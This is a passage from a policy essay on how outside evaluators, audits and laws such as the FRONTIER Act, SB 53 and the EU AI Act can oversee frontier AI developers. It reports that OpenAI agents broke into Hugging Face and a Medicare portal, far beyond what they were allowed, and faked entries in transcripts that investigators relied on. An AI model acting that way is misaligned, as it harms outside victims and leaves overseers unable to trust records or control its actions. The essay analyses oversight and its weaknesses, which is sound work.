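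This design has not been tested. Several of its authors work for organisations that could gain business from it, including METR and Apollo. Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout, who wrote the proposals on punitive damages and insurance, are also authors. Not every author endorses every part of the design.

### How METR investigated OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data.

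The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit it provided 1,196, including some from the first set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR estimated that these agents had written well over 95 percent of the board's messages. With only the first set, it would have been much harder to say how many agents took part.

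METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. It needed the access because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), too long for its three investigators to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the activity under investigation. They warned that the agents were often unreliable and their work was hard to check.

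OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited METR to thirty verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR could still tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise.

The agreed scope was a more serious limit. METR answered seven questions, including which models were involved, how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed their actions. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

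The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not fully trust the records. Agents had faked entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and METR could not rule out subtler tampering. Auditors may therefore have to guard against deception by AI models even when the company is honest.

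METR also admitted to a non-financial conflict of interest. It needs good relations with the companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

Outsiders also had doubts about the arrangement. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. Even so, METR published its report only 44 days after the attack ended, and the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account if the company had not let outsiders examine the incident.

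### Evaluators inside the companies

The main attempt to give outsiders better access has been to embed evaluators inside companies. These evaluators have access close to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training instead of first examining it shortly before release. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

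Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thought the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

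On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

Accenture does not meet the condition about other business. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Accenture found a serious fault in Anthropic's models, it could damage that joint business. American accounting had a similar problem. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Since 2002 the law has barred auditors of listed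 companies from selling most consulting services to the clients they audit. However, Accenture can hire and train more people than any nonprofit evaluator can.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is stronger. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes six METR employees with desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged communications or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the company has redacted too much, it can say so publicly.

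Anthropic grants this access in three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators study particular questions and publish only with Anthropic's consent. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish freely, subject to the same limited redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which specialises in biological dangers, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR published reviews of two other parts of that report, on 20 October and 5 November.

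Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at a frontier developer would struggle to read everything they were allowed to see. He still thought it was better to have them than not.

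OpenAI moved more slowly and was still negotiating contracts when it dismissed its three safety researchers in October. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR would examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

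Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and Apollo could neither establish this independently nor get OpenAI to confirm it, Apollo could report only that the company had refused to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps out gossip but makes interviews less useful when written records are incomplete.

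thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, which is less than an employee's general access. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

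1. **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** to assess independently whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal and external checkers, and see that the company fixes what they find.

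The layers are sensible, and several existed before the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the accord lets each company choose its own outside checker. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not set up a common auditor or specify how to test, and the companies are to meet and develop the standards themselves.

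The wording lets a company choose "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so it might hire someone to test a few safeguards without examining how the company makes decisions. Under the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the results go to the board committee, but no one is required to publish them. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

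Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord. The article is introduced with the question of who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The accord has no equivalent of the supervisory body in the January proposal, and a company that hired a careless auditor would still keep its promise.

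### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose she would lose a $2 million contract by reporting a failure, and that a second team re-checks one in five of her reports and catches any false report it re-checks. The penalty for a false report would have to exceed $10 million to make honesty pay better than lying. If someone other than the company assigned her to it and paid her a fixed fee, reporting the failure would not lose her the contract, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

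Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required certain factories to have a yearly pollution audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to keep the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers re-measured a sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

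Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The same auditing firms reported more honestly when the researchers assigned and paid them than when the factories did, so the improvement came from incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

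Pollution also fell by a modest average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much factories differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The results, published in 2013, are unusually strong evidence because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the re-checks.

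The central pool is the easiest part to copy for AI. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and an independent body could hire the evaluators. This could start before people agree on exactly how to measure a model's danger.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluators. Gujarat had enough similar auditors to share out the factories. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and their expertise differs. An expert in engineered viruses cannot easily replace someone who studies how models deceive people. Each new evaluator would also have to learn a company's systems and gain access to its secrets, which increases the risk that those secrets are stolen. Assigning evaluators by expertise, through a body the companies do not control, would keep much of the benefit of random assignment.

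Re-checking would be harder still in AI, because two honest teams may disagree about what a test shows. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, and most existing standards predate general-purpose AI. A second team could at least rerun the same tests and read the same records, which would catch invented results and careless work but would not settle whether the tests were the right ones.

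A central fund would also leave evaluators dependent on AI companies for access. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from other funders, but it still needs the companies to give it access to their models and records. The law required the factories in Gujarat to accept an audit, whereas an AI company can stop inviting METR back.

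Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who share a company's outlook may share its blind spots even if the company doesn't pay them. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is evidence against outright capture, because a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish it. But METR could still treat Anthropic more gently in cases that outsiders cannot see.

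### When nothing has to follow

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, has pointed out that a finding changes little if nobody has to act on it. On the four questions about any check, evaluators now do fairly well on what they can see, at least at Anthropic, and the picture is mixed on whom they depend on. They cannot stop anything. METR's finding in May did not oblige Anthropic to rewrite its report or delay a model.

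Another trial in Gujarat supports the Center's point. Duflo and her colleagues arranged for the state's regulator to inspect a random group of factories more often. These factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for violations, but the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and their average pollution did not fall significantly. The audit trial worked better, but its auditors' honest reports also went to a regulator that could close a factory.

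AI evaluators may have some influence without legal powers. Their reports can affect customers, investors and recruits, and an honest company may fix a problem once it knows about it. A board can also supply the power that evaluators lack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so an evaluator that reported directly to it could give it the information it needs to stop a dangerous model. The accord already asks each company to send outside evaluators' findings to a board committee, but it does not require the committee to delay a release when the findings are bad.

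An evaluator working inside a company can warn managers while a model is still in training, much earlier than a court could act. Published reports come later. Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, slightly longer than the usual gap between major models, so the next model may be out before the public learns what Apollo found about the current one.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues for the voluntary approach. Its argument is worth taking seriously while the methods are this unsettled. In July, METR could spend two days at OpenAI looking at records the company had selected. By October, it had six people inside Anthropic whose reports the company could not veto. A law written in July might have locked in the weaker arrangement, or required tests that were out of date within a year. Companies may also be franker with people they have invited than with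 officials who could punish them.

But most of this progress came after the attack on Hugging Face, when both companies were under heavy pressure from the public and politicians, and it may not last once the pressure eases. Careless developers, who most need outside evaluation, are also the least likely to allow it voluntarily. They have more to fear from an evaluator than careful developers do, which gives them a reason to choose a lenient auditor, narrow the questions or leave the accord, and evaluators have no power to stop them from leaving.

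## Laws that let public authorities inspect, block and punish

Laws apply even to careless developers that decline to invite evaluators. By December 2026, California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI was in force, New York's was about to take effect, and the European Commission could order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Congress was still considering bills, some of which would give American officials a similar power.

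### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report their risk assessments when they release a new model. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

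The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. A framework that says the company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. A company can also drop a clear promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the $10 billion that the developer in the first example expected to earn from a release.

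The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. One clause requires a developer to report losing control of a model if this kills or injures someone. It would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

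New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge the model itself and not only the company's paperwork. The final law, which the governor negotiated with the bill's sponsors, leaves that rule out.

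### Compulsory audits

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares three state laws on frontier AI and finds that only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, so companies there can no longer opt out of outside scrutiny.

How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor judges. Suppose a company's framework promises ten hours of testing for each new model. An auditor who checks only compliance can confirm that the company did ten hours, but has no reason to ask whether the model was powerful enough to need a thousand. Checking compliance is easier and leaves less room for argument than judging whether the promises are adequate, but it rewards companies that promise little.

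California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, give the public a way to report their misconduct, and limit when they can take jobs with companies they have recently audited. These rules are modest, but they address the weakness Arthur Andersen showed as Enron's auditor, and they don't depend on agreement about how to measure a model's danger.

### What the European Commission can order

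The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

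The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests, and its access may include a model's source code. It can appoint independent experts to test the model, and a scientific panel can alert it to a danger. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores one of these orders, which the Act calls requests, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

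The Commission does not depend on the companies for money, appointments or permission to inspect, so it is much more independent than METR. But a company does not need approval before it releases a model, so officials may start investigating only after millions of people are using it. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### Regulatory markets

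Governments struggle to hire people who can examine a frontier model, because the same people can earn far more at the companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a way around this, called a regulatory market, which she first applied to AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest methods that worked. Government would measure the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly.

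For example, suppose government sets a limit for self-driving cars of one death per 100 million miles and licenses three private regulators. If one regulator's clients have two deaths per 100 million miles, officials can see this within a year or so and close that regulator down without needing to understand the software.

Catastrophes are too rare for government to judge verifiers by their clients' safety records. Suppose a strict verifier keeps its clients' chance of a disaster to 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lax one allows 1 in 100. After five years, the strict verifier has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 95 percent chance. Government probably couldn't tell them apart, and companies would have reason to prefer the cheaper, less demanding one. Officials would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed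 to make unnecessary. They would need less of it, though, because they would supervise a few verifiers instead of testing every model.

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House, proposed a voluntary version in a 2025 paper on private governance. Developers that submitted to oversight by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse their models. If the body lost its licence for negligence, all its clients would lose that protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. SB 813, a California bill introduced the same year, would similarly have given developers certified by a licensed body a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

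The drawback of this arrangement is weaker liability. In the earlier spending example, a company whose possible loss fell from $300 billion to $100 billion would cut its safety spending from about $2.2 billion to nothing. If certification had that effect, the public would rely entirely on the private body for protection.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act, the most developed American bill, would require the largest companies to use licensed verifiers and would not shield those companies from lawsuits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it together, and it was introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers listed above it.

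| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
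| Very large | Over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The spending test covers a company that has raised billions but sells little. But the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds and not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the company would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

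The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face. The company would have to report the incident to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could ask for the report, but nobody would have to tell the victim. After the break-in to the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have met this duty without telling the Australian government.

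Officials may also disagree with companies about what "loss of control" means, since the bill does not define it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a different proposal, noting that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

### What the verifier judges

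The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier would assess whether the framework and everything built on it are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees this as a way to use the industry's specialists without writing technical standards into law.

The bill defines a company's precautions as "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The release in the first example would fail if the chance of disaster were 1 in 500 and pass if it were 1 in 5,000. Somebody other than the company makes the calculation, which includes harm to outsiders.

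However, a model whose benefits outweigh its risk would meet this standard even if it lacked safeguards that cost much less than the harm they would prevent. A standard that also required every precaution worth its cost would close this gap.

A verifier would have a right of access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give its opinion on whether that response was adequate. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later learned something that overturned its findings, it would have seven days to report it.

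But the bill does not directly punish a company for rejecting the verifier's advice, even if the company does so openly. Its penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply to a company that fails to hire a verifier, denies the verifier access, fails to report or misleads the government. The Under Secretary's later regulations might require corrections in some circumstances. Even if they did not, an adverse opinion would matter, because prosecutors, investors and the Secretary of Commerce could read it.

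The verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding, but the company it checks would choose it from among those with a licence. That is close to the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check the findings, which is similar to Gujarat's re-checks, but the bill would not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a central fund.

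Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, but the bill does so only in part. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out not to be acceptably safe. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only in cases of death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This immunity may be necessary, since few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. It leaves the risk of losing the licence as the main incentive to be careful, and a lax verifier would probably keep a clean record for years.

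The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and companies would have at least a year after the first verifier with spare capacity received its licence. In those eighteen months or so, a developer releasing a major model every 110 days could release five.

### Emergency orders and the courts

If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting its development, release or use inside the company. A verifier could not stop a model itself. It would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it reached the same conclusion, but the Secretary could act without a verifier's report.

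The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. The Secretary also would not have to weigh the model's benefits, so an order could suspend a model that a verifier had judged acceptable.

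The first order would be provisional. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger left no time. If the Secretary served the order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. The order would lapse by 15 April unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

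A court could review the provisional order only after a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge, although a second provisional order would need materially different facts. The hearing is a weak substitute for judicial review because the Secretary would decide it. This breaks the old rule that no one should judge their own case, which here protects a company from an official.

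The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to move quickly. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not simply because he or she would have judged the risk differently. The Secretary would also have to send each order to congressional committees within three days.

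A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. If it expected to earn $10 billion from a release, it could pay the maximum for 1,000 days before using up those earnings, so the prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order is the stronger deterrent. An order would still come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

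A company can obey an order to switch off a model only if it has the technical means to do so, which the FRONTIER Act assumes. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require top AI companies to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to use them (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

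The emergency section would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI had argued that officials were relying on powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, and that Congress should fix this soon. But an official who cited a different danger, such as a foreign government's access to the model, might still be able to use the older powers.

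### What would happen to state laws

In return for federal oversight, the bill would exempt AI developers from new substantive state obligations to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Because the bill refers to "new" obligations, it is unclear whether those already in force in California, New York and Illinois would remain. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws such as those on negligence. State attorneys general could also enforce much of the federal law.

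According to DLA Piper, an earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. The FRONTIER Act's restriction is narrower but has no end date.

Companies reasonably object to fifty sets of rules, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. But with state law displaced, a state with a stricter law could no longer make up for a federal official who neglected the job. The bill also has no section protecting employees who report a danger. California's protection for them would probably survive, because it falls outside the three displaced areas, but employees in other states would gain no protection.

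### Approval before release

Under an emergency power, a model stays in use until an official acts, whereas an approval requirement keeps it off the market until an official approves it. The difference matters most when the official is unsure. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the FDA in 1960, she did not know that it harmed babies, and she would have had too little evidence to ban it under an emergency power. Because the drug needed approval, she only had to find the evidence of safety inadequate to keep it off the market.

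In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI models much as governments regulate aircraft. A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified it, and the regulator can ground it afterwards. The American regulator delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 Max to Boeing's own employees, certified the plane in 2017, and grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. The power to refuse approval did not prevent the crashes, because the regulator relied on Boeing to tell it what was dangerous.

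Aircraft regulators also know far more about aircraft than an AI regulator would know about AI. They have a century of crashes to learn from, and engineers agree about what makes a wing strong enough. An AI regulator could not yet write a comparable standard, so its approval would rest more on judgment. That makes both mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals more likely.

The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would require a review before release that covers a narrower set of risks. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models and information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Substantially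 modified models would need a new review.

The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The deadline supports his claim, since it would limit the delay to about two months.

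American drug law once worked similarly. Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. Kelsey held back thalidomide by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. More than a year passed before German doctors linked the drug to birth defects. Under the limits in the American AI Security Act, her time would have run out long before they found the link. Congress ended automatic approval for drugs in 1962.

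A deadline also makes the law's strength depend on whether the agency has enough staff to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about another proposal, which would let developers release a model if government testers did not finish in time. Suppose the NSA could complete six reviews in two months and companies submitted ten models. Four could be released without a finished review, and companies would learn to submit models when the agency was busiest.

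The NSA has expertise in hacking that few civilian agencies can match, and its reviewers can see classified information about attackers. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But the NSA also hacks foreign computers, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to assess. Its review would cover the danger that a model escapes its developer's control without anyone meaning to misuse it only where that danger overlaps with hacking.

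Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would use federal charters. Unlike product approval, a charter applies to the whole company. The federal government already charters national banks. It doesn't approve each loan, but it sends in examiners and can take control of a failing bank. A charter for an AI company could cover decisions about staff, security and internal research that a review of one model would miss. It would also give officials power over everything the company does, and they might hesitate to withdraw it because that step is so drastic, as the Swiss regulator hesitated over Credit Suisse.

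### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

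BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days for this period and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Formally, a developer that refused access would break no rule and face no penalty, although officials can pressure companies in other ways.

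The order's practical advantage is that it could start immediately. Early access gives the government and some defenders time to repair their systems, the benefit Kapoor and Narayanan see in testing before release. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

### Models used only inside the company

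The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a developer may use an unreleased model for months to help build the next one. A law that applies only once a model is released covers neither case.

| Law or bill | What officials learn about internal use | Whether they can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months | No |
| EU AI Act | Mainly information about models meant for the market | No, but they can stop a sale |
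| FRONTIER Act | The developer's summaries and the verifier's reports | Yes, by emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | Little until the developer plans a release | No |
| Executive order | Only what the developer volunteers | No |

The FRONTIER Act reaches furthest inside the company, but it might not have prevented the attack in July. A verifier would have helped only if it had asked for the records of the unauthorised traffic in May and understood them sooner than OpenAI's engineers did. Even then, the Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk before acting, and the attack did far less harm than the bill's definition describes. The Act would, however, have changed the response to the attack. OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control, and the Under Secretary could have ordered a wider investigation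 than the one METR was allowed to make.

### What the new Congress may do

None of these federal bills was law in early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees and gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer announced in September and introduced on 10 November, was before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Jayapal's proposal for charters was still a framework.

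Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Democrats would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill on frontier AI, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him, assuming every member voted.

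Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would fix some of the bill's weaknesses, but Obernolte had not agreed to them. Without him, the bill might pass the House more easily but lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

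Other members of Congress want stricter laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Crowell & Moring also lists bills that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, which would help companies in Hugging Face's position.

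Compulsory incident reporting looks like the measure most likely to pass. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, in Senator Maria Cantwell's framework and in a plan from a group of business leaders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome it. It would also place little burden on a careful company. Members of both parties also support a power to stop a model, but they disagree about who should hold it. The current bills name the Secretary of Commerce, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA, all of which answer to the President.

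## Limits on the overseers: capture, state power and the cost of delay

An official who can stop a dangerous AI model can also stop a harmless one, shield the largest companies from competition, or punish a company that has angered the President. The argument's fifth premise is that people can build checks that do more good than harm. Critics reply that the industry would capture its overseers, that governments would gain too much power, and that delay would do more harm than it prevented.

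### How an industry captures its regulator

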